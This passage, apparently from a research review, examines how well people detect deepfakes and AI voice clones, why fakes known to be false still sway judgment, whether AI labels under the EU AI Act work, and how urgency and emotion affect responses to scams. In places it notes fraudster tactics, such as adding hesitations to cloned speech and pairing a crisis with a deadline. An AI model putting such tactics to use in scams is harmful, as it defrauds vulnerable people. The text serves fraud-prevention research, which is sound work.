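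The same habit makes people suspect real speakers. Listeners mistook human recordings for AI because the speech sounded monotonous or "too flawless". A bank employee who reads carefully from a script might be mistaken for AI for the same reason. A fraudster can make an AI voice sound less flawless by typing hesitations into the text. Some listeners judged by the setting. One was sure a voice was AI-generated because a bank would use AI for customer service.

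Visual flaws become less useful as clues in a similar way. In *FakeParts* (2025), participants found obvious changes of style easier to detect than small edits within a real video, and they had more trouble with videos from Google's Veo 2 because the motion was more coherent. Advice to look for jerky movement would help less with Veo 2 than with a generator that produces less coherent motion, and it could mislead viewers who took smooth movement as proof that a video was real. People who make fakes can also generate several versions and use only the one without visible faults, so the fakes a victim sees may be better than the generator's average output.

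### What happens when people look for fakes

*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023) compared people who had a warning with people who did not. British participants watched five videos of the actor Tom Cruise. Two groups received no warning. One saw only real videos, and the other saw four real ones and a deepfake by a visual effects artist. Afterwards, 32.9% of those who had seen the deepfake reported something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of those who had not.

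A third group was warned that at least one of the five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6% selected just the deepfake, close to the 20% expected from choosing one video at random. However, 45% of participants selected more than one video, which meant they suspected at least one real video and were counted as wrong even if they had also selected the deepfake. Of those who selected exactly one, 39.3% were right, about twice the rate expected from chance, so the warned viewers did have some skill.

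The study used a single handmade face swap that predates current generators, so its percentages are now mostly of historical interest. Its finding about untargeted suspicion is less dated. Among the unwarned participants, those who already knew about deepfakes were more likely to report an oddity, but seeing the deepfake did not significantly increase their reports, so their added suspicion did not make them noticeably better at finding a fake.

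General warnings can have the same effect. Lewis and colleagues cite experiments by Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow in which a warning that deepfakes exist made viewers more inclined to disbelieve the accompanying videos, real or fake. Such a warning leads people to expect fakes without teaching them how to recognise one, so they need less evidence to answer "fake" but are no better at telling fake from real. A politician caught on a genuine recording can exploit this by calling it a deepfake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Warnings about a specific video can limit the spread of distrust, but viewers have to trust whoever issued them.

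### When people do better

People can be fairly good at catching poor or conspicuous fakes. In *FakeParts*, 80 participants classified 75.3% of clips correctly and outperformed every automated detector in the comparison. Listeners also have an advantage with clones that speak their native language, according to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*

Familiarity with the person can help. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) lists it among the influences on detection, and Tang and Groh cite research in which people who knew a speaker were less likely to mistake two real recordings of that speaker for different people. Someone who knows a voice well should therefore raise fewer false alarms, which makes each doubt more informative. But knowing Tom Cruise's work did not help Lewis and colleagues' participants find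 the deepfake, though knowing an actor's work may differ from knowing a family member. Fraudsters can also exploit familiarity by imitating people the victim knows, as in the Arup video call.

Training has had mixed results. Stockner and colleagues found average accuracy of 62.2% in experiments that tried to improve detection of fake faces, compared with 56.1% overall. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, played 30 Mandarin speakers about 12 minutes of recordings labelled "human" or "AI". Sensitivity to human speech rose from a d′ of 0.38 to 0.54, but the improvement across all types of speech narrowly missed statistical significance. Listeners also answered "AI" more often, which was a clearer change. This suited the experiment, where two-thirds of the recordings were AI-generated, but it would cause many false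 alarms in ordinary phone calls. After training, the listeners' brain responses differed between human and AI speech, so longer or better training might teach them to use differences they already register.

Pooling several people's judgments can cancel out individual mistakes. If each person is right 65% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 72% of the time among three people and 85% among eleven. But a good fake tends to fool people in the same way. When most listeners take an AI voice for a human, as with the call about bank fraud, adding listeners makes a wrong majority more likely. Most victims of phone scams are also alone when they have to decide.

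For *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 Americans to mark any part of a recording that sounded artificial. Listeners marked only 8.3% of fully synthetic speech, but they rated those recordings as more mechanical and lower in quality than real ones. The researchers suggest that people can feel something is off without deciding that the speech is artificial.

The scoring may account for some of that gap. It divided recordings into slices of a fifth of a second, so a listener who thought a whole recording was fake but flagged only one moment scored close to zero. The researchers' voting rule, which combined the listeners' markings, classed all five fully synthetic recordings as partly synthetic. Those verdicts were technically wrong but would have been enough to prompt a check. The rule also misclassified one of the five authentic recordings, and with so few recordings,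 neither rate is precise.

### How much of the problem is a failure to detect

When people have only a voice to judge by, the main problem is that they fail to detect fakes. In a study by Lavan and colleagues, listeners judged 58% of voice clones to be human. People with the same accuracy who acted on every doubt would still miss more than half of the clones, and they would challenge 38% of genuine callers. Urging them to trust their instincts would mainly lead them to challenge more callers of both kinds. Acting on doubt helps more when fakes are less convincing, because people catch more of them and suspect fewer real items.

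A fraud usually involves more than a voice or a face. People can notice that a request is odd, as the Arup worker did, without any skill at spotting deepfakes. Being unable to detect a fake also cannot explain why someone who still finds a request suspicious complies anyway.

Poor detection also weakens the case for waiting until something sounds wrong before checking. If one call in 100 used a cloned voice and listeners detected clones as well as Lavan and colleagues' participants did, the chance of a clone would be 1.1% when listeners doubted the voice and 0.9% when they did not. A request important enough to justify calling back on a known number after an odd-sounding call therefore almost always justifies doing so after a convincing one.

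## Why content known to be fake still shapes judgment

In experiments, many viewers who accept that a video is fake still rely on it when judging the person shown, which is an example of the continued influence effect. Reliable warnings can therefore spare viewers from having to detect fakes themselves, but they do not always stop those fakes from influencing viewers' judgment.

Measuring the effect takes three groups. One sees the fake without a warning, another sees it with a warning, and a control group never receives the false information. The share of the fake's influence that survives the warning is

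share left = (warned − control) / (unwarned − control)

If the unwarned group rates a man's guilt at 8 out of 10, the warned group at 5 and the control group at 2, then half of the content's influence remains after the warning. The content raised the rating by 6 points without the warning and by 3 with it. Without the control group, a researcher could see that the warning lowered the rating from 8 to 5, but not that 5 was still too high.

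### Possible explanations

The simplest explanation is that people remember content even when they distrust it. Someone who saw a fake video of an official taking a bribe may later recall the bribe more readily than the warning that the video was fake. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) showed 365 Americans a lesson about viruses, which for some of them had a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. Viewers found the synthetic versions less credible but learned about as much from them. The lesson was accurate, so viewers were right to learn from it, but the result suggests that distrust doesn't keep content out of memory.

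Another explanation is that people keep relying on fake content because rejecting it can leave a gap in their understanding of an event. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) describes theories in which this gap is uncomfortable enough that people fill it with whatever information they have, accurate or not. For example, someone who learns that the evidence against a suspected driver was fake, but not who caused the crash, still has no other driver to blame. If this explanation is right, naming the real driver should help more than repeating that the evidence was fake.

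Viewers may also take a fake as a hint of something true. If they see a forged video of an official confessing to bribery, they might suppose that nobody would forge such a video of someone with a spotless reputation. If forgers were twice as likely to target a corrupt official as an honest one, the video would double the odds that the official was corrupt, even for a viewer certain that it was forged. That conclusion follows from the assumption about forgers, but the assumption may be wrong, and an explanation of who made the video and why could correct it.

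### Fake confessions with a warning beforehand

The most direct evidence comes from three experiments in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* by Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), who preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plans for all three.

The first experiment had 175 participants in the United States, who read a short introduction to John Carter, a fictional local official, and watched a 60-second video apparently filmed in secret in a bar. Seventy-five of them watched a face-swapped deepfake in which Carter admitted taking a bribe, after receiving a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". The other 100, the control group, received no warning and watched a real version in which noise from a slot machine covered the incriminating words. Participants then rated Carter's guilt from −3 ("definitely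 not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

The warned group averaged 0.87 and the control group −0.40. Of the 52 warned viewers who said the video was a deepfake, 53.8% still judged Carter guilty based on the video, compared with 12.0% of the control group.

The second experiment, with 275 participants, used the same videos but tested more combinations of video and warning. Among viewers who accepted that the deepfake was fake, 44.7% still judged Carter guilty based on it, compared with 10.4% of the control group. The third experiment, with 223 participants in the United Kingdom, used a fully AI-generated video of Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer, confessing that someone had seen her eating meat. Half of those who accepted that the video was fake still believed the confession. This experiment had no neutral control group, so we don't know how many people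 would have suspected Palmer anyway.

The published counts also reveal what happened among people who received a warning but did not accept that the deepfake was fake.

| Experiment | Judged guilty from the video, among those who accepted it was fake | Among those who did not accept it | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bribery) | 53.8% (28 of 52) | 52.2% (12 of 23) | 12.0% |
| 2 (bribery) | 44.7% (21 of 47) | 74.1% (20 of 27) | 10.4% |
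| 3 (eating meat) | 50.0% (15 of 30) | 65.0% (13 of 20) | None |

In the second and third experiments, participants who accepted that the video was fake made fewer guilty judgments than those who didn't, but the first experiment showed no visible difference. The groups were small and participants were not randomly assigned to them, so the differences are only a rough guide.

Some of the people in the table's first column were probably not very sure that the video was fake, because Clark and Lewandowsky combined "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" when they counted who believed it was a deepfake. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 60% chance that the video is fake, a 95% chance that Carter is guilty if it is real, and a 10% chance that he is guilty if it is fake. The overall chance of guilt is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.10, or 44%. This viewer has weakly accepted the warning and still has good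 reason to suspect Carter. For a viewer who is 95% sure that the video is fake, the chance of guilt falls to 14%. Reporting the results separately for people who answered "definitely" would show how much of the video's influence comes from weak acceptance.

The attention check may also have inflated the effect. The bribery experiments excluded viewers of the confession who could not remember where Carter said the money was hidden. This would have removed anyone who stopped listening after hearing that the video was fake, which is how one might hope people would respond to the warning. The check excluded 29 people from the first experiment.

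### A general warning lowered guilt ratings for real videos too

Some participants in the second experiment saw only a general warning, which asked them to be aware that deepfake videos exist. The control group's average guilt rating was −0.29, and the other groups' averages were:

| Warning | Deepfake | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific to this video | 0.62 | 1.29 |

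By the formula above, the specific warning left 37% of the deepfake's influence intact and the general warning left 42%. The difference was not statistically significant, but with groups of 34 and 40 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

But the general warning lowered people's guilt ratings without making them more likely to say that the deepfake was fake, which is the reverse of the continued influence effect. Perhaps it made them want more evidence before calling anyone guilty. That would also explain why it reduced the real confession's influence by 28%, even though viewers had no reason to discount that confession. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against general warnings because they may add to distrust of all video.

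The specific warning did similar harm when the researchers attached it to the real video. Viewers became more likely to call the recording a deepfake, and it lost 36% of its influence. A guilty official could therefore benefit from having a genuine recording flagged as fake, although 65.8% of viewers still judged Carter guilty after watching the flagged recording.

### Discrediting a witness who never spoke

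Attacking the credibility of the person in a deepfake video might remove any influence that remains after a warning. Spearing and colleagues tested this in two experiments, each with 1,250 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read a briefing about a fictional hit-and-run. All but a control group then watched a deepfake podcast clip in which a woman said she had seen a local politician, Christian Whittaker, driving the car. Half of the viewers received a warning that the clip had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false".

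In both experiments, the warning lowered ratings of Whittaker's guilt, but warned viewers still rated him guiltier than people who had read only the briefing. Each group had roughly 250 people, so these results show more firmly than Clark and Lewandowsky's that warnings reduce influence without removing it.

In the first experiment, the researchers tried to make the witness less credible by giving her an Indian accent instead of a British one, because earlier research had found that listeners often trust foreign accents less. But viewers found the Indian-accented witness more reliable and rated Whittaker guiltier after hearing her. The researchers suggest that British participants noticed more faults in synthetic speech when the accent was familiar. Since the accent did not lower her credibility, this experiment could not show whether lower credibility strengthens a warning.

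In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. Both the bad reputation and the warning lowered guilt ratings, but the warning lowered them less when the witness already had a bad reputation. Even with both, the clip kept about half the influence it had when the witness seemed respectable and there was no warning.

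The most likely reason is that the two measures overlap, since both give viewers grounds to ignore what the witness said. Someone who has already dismissed her as a fraudster has less belief left for the warning to remove. In that case, each further reason to distrust her will have less effect. Evidence that someone else was driving might do more, because it would replace the accusation with another explanation, but neither experiment included any.

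The published statistics imply that the woman's reputation affected warned viewers' ratings, though less than it affected unwarned viewers'. This is odd, because if the video is fake, she never made the accusation, and her honesty is irrelevant to whether Whittaker did it. Some warned viewers must have treated the clip as testimony, either because they doubted the warning or because they did not think through what it meant.

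### Did participants answer the intended question?

Both sets of experiments asked people about a fictional person in a fake video inside an invented story. Clark and Lewandowsky call this "nested fiction" and acknowledge that it may have confused people about what counted as evidence. They point out that viewers readily judge film characters guilty of crimes while knowing that the film is fiction. This comparison supports the use of invented people, but it also suggests that participants' answers may have been consistent. A participant could have understood "Is John Carter guilty?" as a question about the plot and "Is the video a deepfake?" as a question about how the footage was made, and answered yes to both without contradiction.

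The first experiment's results fit this explanation well, since people judged Carter guilty equally often whether or not they thought the video was fake. Participants also misunderstood another question, about whether the video showed "what actually happened". Some answered that the video showed a man describing a bribe, not the bribe itself, and others commented on the noise covering his words. Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign of confusion about the nested story in participants' written explanations of their guilt ratings. But people who misread a question seldom mention it, so those explanations are only limited evidence that participants understood.

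Spearing and colleagues' design is somewhat better protected because the crash happened whether or not the video was real, and unrelated questions partly disguised the purpose of the study. But readers may think the suspect did it simply because the story names no one else. A better test would include several suspects and state plainly, within the story, that investigators had proved the accusation was a forgery.

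### Fakes of real politicians

Using real politicians avoids the problem of invented characters. Michael Hameleers and colleagues followed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands for about a week in 2021 for *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (*Communication Research*, 2026). According to Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026), the American deepfake made Nancy Pelosi appear to sympathise with the Capitol rioters, and the Dutch one made Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, appear to give an anti-immigrant speech.

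Participants found the deepfakes much less believable than genuine videos, but their opinions of both politicians still fell, most of all among the politicians' supporters. Fact-checks shown right after the videos reduced belief further but did not repair the politicians' reputations, and general advice on spotting false news had almost no effect. The damage had largely faded by the end of the week. This is evidence against the idea that the damage grows over time because people soon forget a correction but remember the accusation.

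Low average belief and a damaged reputation do not together prove continued influence, because the minority who believed the videos may have accounted for the damage. A related experiment with 1,187 people, *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024), found that implausible deepfakes of a prominent Democrat were less credible than plausible ones but hurt the politician more. Partial belief could produce even this result. If an outrageous statement would lower viewers' opinion by 5 points if real, and they give it a 20% chance of being real, the expected drop is 1 point. A mild statement with a 1-point penalty and a 60% chance of being real would lower their opinion by only 0.6 points. The fact-check result is harder to explain this way, because reducing belief should have reduced the damage as well.

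One study found that a thorough correction can work. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) tested political deepfakes that a first-year undergraduate had made quickly with easily available tools. PsyPost reported that the targets included Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald, two leading Irish politicians. Among 443 participants, the fakes planted false memories of invented scandals and in some cases reduced stated voting intention by up to 20%, though they did not consistently outperform the same stories in plain text. After the researchers explained the deception, a follow-up with 300 people found no lasting measurable change in beliefs or memories. Unlike a one-line warning, a debriefing tells participants who invented the story and why. Some of the effect may also have faded on its own, as it did in the study by Hameleers and colleagues.

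None of these participants had to make a decision with real consequences, since rating a stranger "maybe guilty" takes a second and harms nobody. Clark and Lewandowsky came closest to testing a practical decision when they asked whether Carter was suitable for public office, and warned viewers were markedly more negative than the control group. Real stakes could make people take a warning more seriously, as a juror might, but they could also make a small doubt decisive. For example, an employer choosing between two equal candidates loses little by rejecting the one who appeared in a fake confession.

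Continued influence therefore threatens reputations more than bank accounts. A fake confession can leave a bad impression of the person shown even after viewers know it is fake. But knowing that the boss did not make a payment request removes the reason to pay, as it would have for the Arup worker if he had accepted that his video call was fake.

### Labels that only say "AI-generated"

Labels that disclose AI authorship without saying the content is false have had little effect on persuasion. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies, which shifted their views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Telling readers that an AI model or a human expert had written the message did not significantly change how much it persuaded them, how accurate they judged it or how willing they were to share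 it, although 92.0% believed the label they saw.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found a similar result for conversations with a chatbot. Support for a policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with an AI disclosure that included the EU's label for AI-generated content. Nearly everyone (97.8%) remembered the label. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points, so the label might have removed at most about 29% of the persuasion. Disclosing that the chatbot was meant to persuade did reduce its influence.

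These results don't add to the evidence of continued influence, because an argument for paying college athletes is as good or bad as its reasons, whoever wrote it. A reader who learns that AI wrote it doesn't have to discard it. A confession is different because its value as evidence depends on whether the person really made it. Intent to persuade also matters when judging an argument, since it suggests that the speaker may have left out the other side.

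AI labels mainly affect what people think of the content itself. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made content seem less accurate but had only limited effects beyond that. Awareness of AI can even turn people against a message. *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* (2026) found that the images reduced support when people suspected they were AI-generated. The images still influenced these viewers, but in the opposite direction from the one intended.

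### What this means for Article 50

The European Union relies on disclosure in its AI Act, the bloc's main law on artificial intelligence. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 50*, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificially generated or manipulated, at the latest when a person first sees or hears it. Companies that provide generative AI must also put machine-readable marks in its output. (The Act deals with human oversight of high-risk systems separately, in Article 14.)

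These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Older systems had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed a voluntary code on how to comply. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among them.

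The Commission expects disclosure to reduce "the risk of deception and manipulation" (*Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026). The experiments support the claim about deception more than the claim about manipulation, because people mostly believe and remember labels but the content still influences them. The warnings in the deepfake experiments were stronger than the law requires. Spearing and colleagues showed theirs alone on the screen for at least five seconds and said that the content was probably false, whereas a compliant label need only disclose that the video is artificial. Showing the label before the video would not solve the problem, since both research teams already did this with their warnings.

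Disclosure also depends on whoever publishes the deepfake cooperating. The Act does not cover someone who makes one for personal, non-professional purposes, and a fraudster is unlikely to obey it. People who get used to seeing labels may assume that unlabelled videos are real, which researchers call the implied truth effect. Spearing and colleagues note that in other studies warnings instead reduced trust in both true and false content, so it is unclear which effect would prevail.

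Machine-readable marks may be more useful against harmful fakes because the software provider adds them, not the person who publishes the video. A fraudster can strip them out or use a tool that does not add any. But where a mark survives, a platform could use it to find and remove a defamatory deepfake before many people have watched it. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend considering removal or prohibition for this reason, but Article 50 requires only that the content be marked and disclosed.

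## What emotion and time pressure do to a doubt

Phone scammers often invent a crisis and a deadline. For example, a caller says that a relative is in jail and needs bail money within the hour. This pressure may overpower doubts that would otherwise have stopped the payment. It could also strengthen them, since many people have learned to treat a rushed demand for money as a sign of fraud.

### How pressure could work

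Strong feelings may narrow people's attention. *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults* (Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues, 2017) describes a theory that arousal draws attention to the reward a scam promises and away from signs of deception. A frightened person might likewise think only about the threat and never look at the sender's address. If pressure works this way, people under pressure should notice fewer oddities and find scams more believable, and pointing out the oddities should help them.

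A deadline may also leave too little time to check, even for someone who is calm. Someone with a few seconds to read an email cannot inspect its links, and someone with ten minutes to send bail money may not manage to reach the relative who supposedly needs it. Rushed reading should make people worse at telling fake messages from genuine ones, whereas a payment deadline should leave their suspicion intact and only stop them from checking it. More time or a faster way to check would help.

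Finally, pressure may make a wrong refusal seem very costly. Suppose a man gets a call from someone who sounds like his sister and needs $2,000 to get out of danger. If the call is a scam, paying loses $2,000. If it is genuine, refusing would leave her in danger, which he would give $50,000 to avoid. Let p be the probability of a scam. Paying then has an expected cost of p × $2,000, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × $50,000. Refusing is the better choice only if

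p > 50,000 / (50,000 + 2,000) ≈ 96%

The man could be 90% sure that the call is a scam and still sensibly pay, if his only options were to pay or refuse. This explanation predicts that pressure doesn't change how suspicious people are but raises the amount of evidence they need before they refuse, so they comply with more requests, both genuine and fake. Teaching the man to spot fakes would help him little, because he already thinks the call is probably fake.

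Calling his sister's own number would still be his best option, so the scammer also has to keep him from doing it, with a short deadline or a story that the police have taken her phone. That may be why scammers so often combine an emergency with a time limit.

### Less time to read makes people slightly worse judges

Experiments with time limits mostly test how well people judge emails when they have to hurry. In *Email fraud*, Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019) asked 224 university students and staff to rate 36 emails, half of them phishing, on a six-point scale from "definitely phishing" to "definitely legitimate". They gave a randomly chosen group five minutes for the whole task, or about eight seconds per email. The others worked at their own pace and took 10 to 15 minutes.

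Cutting people's reading time by half or more made them slightly worse at judging emails. Sensitivity (d′) was 1.00 with the time limit and 1.19 without it, and the limit accounted for about 3% of the variation between participants. For someone with no bias toward either answer, those values correspond to judging about 69% and 72% of emails correctly.

Sturman, Valenzuela and colleagues (2023), in *The role of cue utilization in the detection of phishing emails*, also found that people distinguished phishing from genuine emails better when they had less time pressure. In two experiments, each with 191 participants, people sorted emails under high or low time pressure. Participants in one experiment did not know that the study was about phishing, while those in the other knew how common phishing was among the emails. Their overall tendency to call an email phishing varied with the number of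 phishing features it contained.

Being busy may do more harm than being rushed. *Why our brains miss red flags about phishing* (Lawson, 2025) describes research by Milena Head's team at McMaster University in which people became significantly worse at spotting suspicious messages while analysing data or switching rapidly between apps. Well-timed cues, such as pop-up reminders, greatly improved their performance. Reminders don't give people more time, so the improvement suggests that these people were short of attention.

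This evidence concerns whether people become suspicious and shows little about what they do afterwards. In Jones's experiment, the researchers set the deadline, so participants had no reason to treat it as a trick by the sender. Participants also faced no consequences at work for rejecting a genuine email, as in Canfield's phishing experiment.

### Emotion raised willingness to buy, but not belief

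Kircanski and colleagues came closer to separating doubt from action. They recruited 116 people aged 65 to 85 and 115 aged 30 to 40, and used a rigged reaction-time game to make them excited, angry or neither. In the exciting version, players lost a large sum early in each round and then gradually won money while hearing applause or a cash register. In the angering version, they won a large sum and then gradually lost money, with booing or a buzzer. The calm version had small stakes and no sounds.

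After each of eight rounds, participants looked for 30 seconds at an advertisement that the US Federal Trade Commission had judged misleading, such as one for a car product that supposedly saved a lot of fuel. They then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they believed its claim and how likely they were to buy the product.

Among participants whose emotions changed as intended, both excitement and anger raised the stated intention to buy (p = .021 and .019), but neither made the advertisements more believable. In the anger group, each additional point of arousal was associated with a 0.30-point higher intention to buy. If arousal worked by hiding the signs of deception, people who missed those signs should have believed the claims more. The results fit better with the idea that emotion makes people readier to act on a claim they find no more convincing than before.

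But the question about buying included an instruction to assume that cost was not a consideration. Someone who doubts that a car product works has little reason to turn it down if the price does not matter. A scam victim's doubt is about losing money, a risk this experiment removed.

A more serious problem is that the main analysis left out everyone who did not respond to the game as intended. The published percentages imply that it kept about 139 of the 231 participants. The researchers kept people in the exciting and angering groups whose feelings rose by at least half a point, and people in the calm group whose arousal stayed below that limit. The comparison was therefore partly between excitable people and placid ones, and excitable people may be more eager to buy whichever game they played. Random assignment would normally rule out this explanation, but it can't do so once people are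 selected by how they reacted.

The effect was weaker when the researchers included everyone. They take this as a sign that arousal was responsible, because people who did not become aroused did not show the effect. But the same pattern would appear if excitable people were keener to buy. It is somewhat reassuring that those who became aroused did not differ significantly from those who did not in characteristics such as education, memory and willingness to take financial risks, but none of these measures how easily a person becomes aroused.

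It is also unclear whether the effect extends to younger adults. In an earlier Stanford News article, *Financial fraud targeting older adults often involves appeals to emotions*, the researchers reported the effect in older adults but said they "did not find these same effects" in younger adults. The published paper names both age groups in its title because the effect did not differ significantly between them. But each combination of age and emotion had only 20 to 26 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers had also predicted that excitement would affect older people most, but it did not.

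### When pressure puts people on guard

In the experiments so far, the researchers applied the pressure. A scammer has to put it into the message, where the target can notice it. In *Unrealistic Promises and Urgent Wording Differently Affect Suspicion of Phishing* (2021), Tornblad, Armstrong and colleagues tested whether people do notice it. They had students judge 12 genuine and 12 phishing emails addressed to a fictional student, Casey Smith. Half of the emails demanded a response within 48 hours or less. The emails also varied in whether Casey stood to gain or lose money and in the amount, which was $5, $50 or $5,000.

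Urgent wording made students more suspicious of genuine emails. It had no detectable effect on their suspicion of phishing emails, although the researchers had expected an increase. Students were more suspicious of phishing emails that promised a financial gain than of those that threatened a loss, and they were most suspicious of those that mentioned $5,000.

Urgent wording did not lower suspicion of either kind of email, which counts against the idea that it makes people less wary. This evidence is weaker than the sample of 353 students suggests. The researchers split the students into two halves and found the same pattern in both, so it did not depend on who took part. But both halves judged the same 24 emails, with one email for each combination of features. The finding about genuine emails comes from comparing six urgent emails with six others, and one or two odd-looking messages could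 have produced much of the difference.

The published statistics also contain an apparent error. For phishing emails in the second half of the sample, the printed p-value for urgency is .056, which is close to significance, but the test statistic beside it implies a p-value of about .66. The students were also poor judges overall. They labeled about 37% of the phishing emails and 33% of the genuine ones as phishing, so they had little skill for urgency to improve or damage.

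Bad feelings can also alert people to fraud. Aalto University's *Emotions help explain why people click phishing emails* describes an experiment in which 41 participants received a phishing email that appeared to concern the task they were working on. It was mildly worded, along the lines of "your task is almost complete". More than half recognised the attempt and did not click, and only a few entered their details on the fake website. Negative emotions led some participants to stop and detect the fraud. Those who fell for it had treated the email as a problem to solve and felt good once they had supplied the information.

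The people who gave away their details were therefore being helpful rather than panicking, and a polite email can encourage helpfulness without making any threat. However, the sample was small, and hindsight may have affected how participants described their emotions. Some participants didn't click even though they hadn't noticed the fraud, so not clicking didn't prove suspicion here either.

The Aalto and Stanford results are compatible. Kircanski and colleagues used a game unrelated to the advertisements to induce excitement and anger, so participants' feelings had no bearing on whether the claims were true. In the Finnish experiment, the email itself caused the unease. A feeling may help people when the suspicious thing causes it but mislead them when something else does. Neither experiment tested this idea directly, but it would help explain why scammers invent a court case or an accident,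 which gives the target something other than the caller to fear.

### The voice-scam survey of 4,100 people

Emotional stories got the most compliance in the largest recent experiment on AI voice scams, which Heiding and colleagues published in July 2026. They randomly assigned 4,100 US adults to 37 conditions, and each participant evaluated one recording or transcript. The scam callers raised a problem with a MasterCard or Gmail account, asked for a donation, or told the listener about a grandmother and the police or a sister in distress. Six AI voice models produced the calls, with human recordings for comparison. They also interviewed 12 people.

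If "yes" and "unsure" both count as compliance, 16.5% of participants complied overall. The highest rate was 36.1%, for a cloned voice of a sister in distress. The odds of compliance with that call were 5.33 times those for the MasterCard scam, which implies a compliance rate of about 10% for the MasterCard scam. Compliance with the Gmail scam was about as low, while the odds for the grandmother and donation stories were about three times those for the MasterCard scam.

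Fear for a sister in trouble does not explain all of these results. When a human voice read the donation appeal, 32.6% of listeners complied. That was nearly as many as for the cloned sister, and more than the 24.1% who complied when a human voice told the grandmother story. A charity appeal normally works through sympathy and involves no danger to the listener's family. People may also see a donation as too small a risk to be worth checking.

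The scam stories also made listeners warier. Compared with neutral conversations, they lowered ratings of the caller's trustworthiness, persuasiveness, human-likeness and general tone. Written transcripts had the same effect as recordings, so the content of the calls must have been at least partly responsible. In the interviews, several people said that an AI voice made them more suspicious than the same words did in writing, where the artificial quality was less obvious.

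Listeners seem to have suspected most voices, human or AI. They correctly identified 70.3% of the AI voices but recognised human voices as human only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time, depending on the recording. If all the remaining answers were "AI", they called between 54% and 76% of human voices AI, a range that includes their rate for AI voices. People who used AI often were no better at recognising it than people who never used it.

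Listeners' ratings of how persuasive the caller was predicted compliance better than anything else the researchers measured, whether or not listeners thought the caller was AI. This suggests that recognising a synthetic voice offers little protection by itself. The result is less informative about what persuades people, because someone who has just decided to help a caller will probably also rate that caller as persuasive. The two answers may mostly reflect the same reaction.

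The survey cannot show how pressure affects a doubt, because participants' choices were hypothetical. A recording cannot respond to hesitation or insist that the listener stay on the line, as a live scammer can, and participants could not phone the real sister. Everyone in a given condition heard the same recording, not a clone of their own sister's voice, so the study did not test how a familiar voice affects people.

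The sister call differed from the MasterCard call in how frightening it was, the caller's relationship to the listener, the kind of help she wanted and the type of voice. Any of these differences could have raised compliance. To isolate the effect of emotion, researchers would need the same sister to make the same request calmly and in tears. To isolate time pressure, they would need versions of the call with and without a deadline.

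Even so, a modest compliance rate can keep a scam going if the calls are cheap. Heiding and colleagues estimate that a human caller at US wages would lose $27 an hour, while three of the AI models would earn between $1 and $3.

Experiments with real calls avoid the problem of hypothetical answers, though they do not isolate pressure either. Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson told 186 university participants to expect a scam call within three months, then telephoned them using 27 scripts. Many were deceived anyway. A general warning evidently does not make people recognise the scam when it comes, but we cannot tell from this result whether those people had doubts and ignored them. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* used both threats and rewards, but the factor it showed to make a significant difference was a faked caller ID.

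### How suspicion changes during a threatening call

Suspicion does not simply fade as a threatening call goes on. For *SCRIPTMIND*, published in January 2026, Korean researchers played 98 people a 40-line scam call, in audio and text, from someone posing as a prosecutor. Participants rated their suspicion at each of five stages. They were split into three groups: one received no alerts, another received a single warning when the caller asked for financial information, and the third received alerts throughout from an AI model that predicted what the scammer would say next.

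| Stage of the call | No alert | One warning | AI alerts throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduces a fake case | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
| Claims the listener is involved | 4.80 | 4.77 | 5.60 |
| Sets up a "recorded investigation" | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
| Asks for financial information | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| Gives notice of a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

Without alerts, participants' suspicion fell by almost a point while the caller built up his story, rose when he asked about money, and fell again when he mentioned a summons. The request for financial information seems to have reminded them what scammers want. Their anxiety stayed stable, so it cannot explain these changes. But they had heard in advance that "the caller may be a real prosecutor or a scammer" and faced no real charges, so this was a weak test of how fear affects suspicion.

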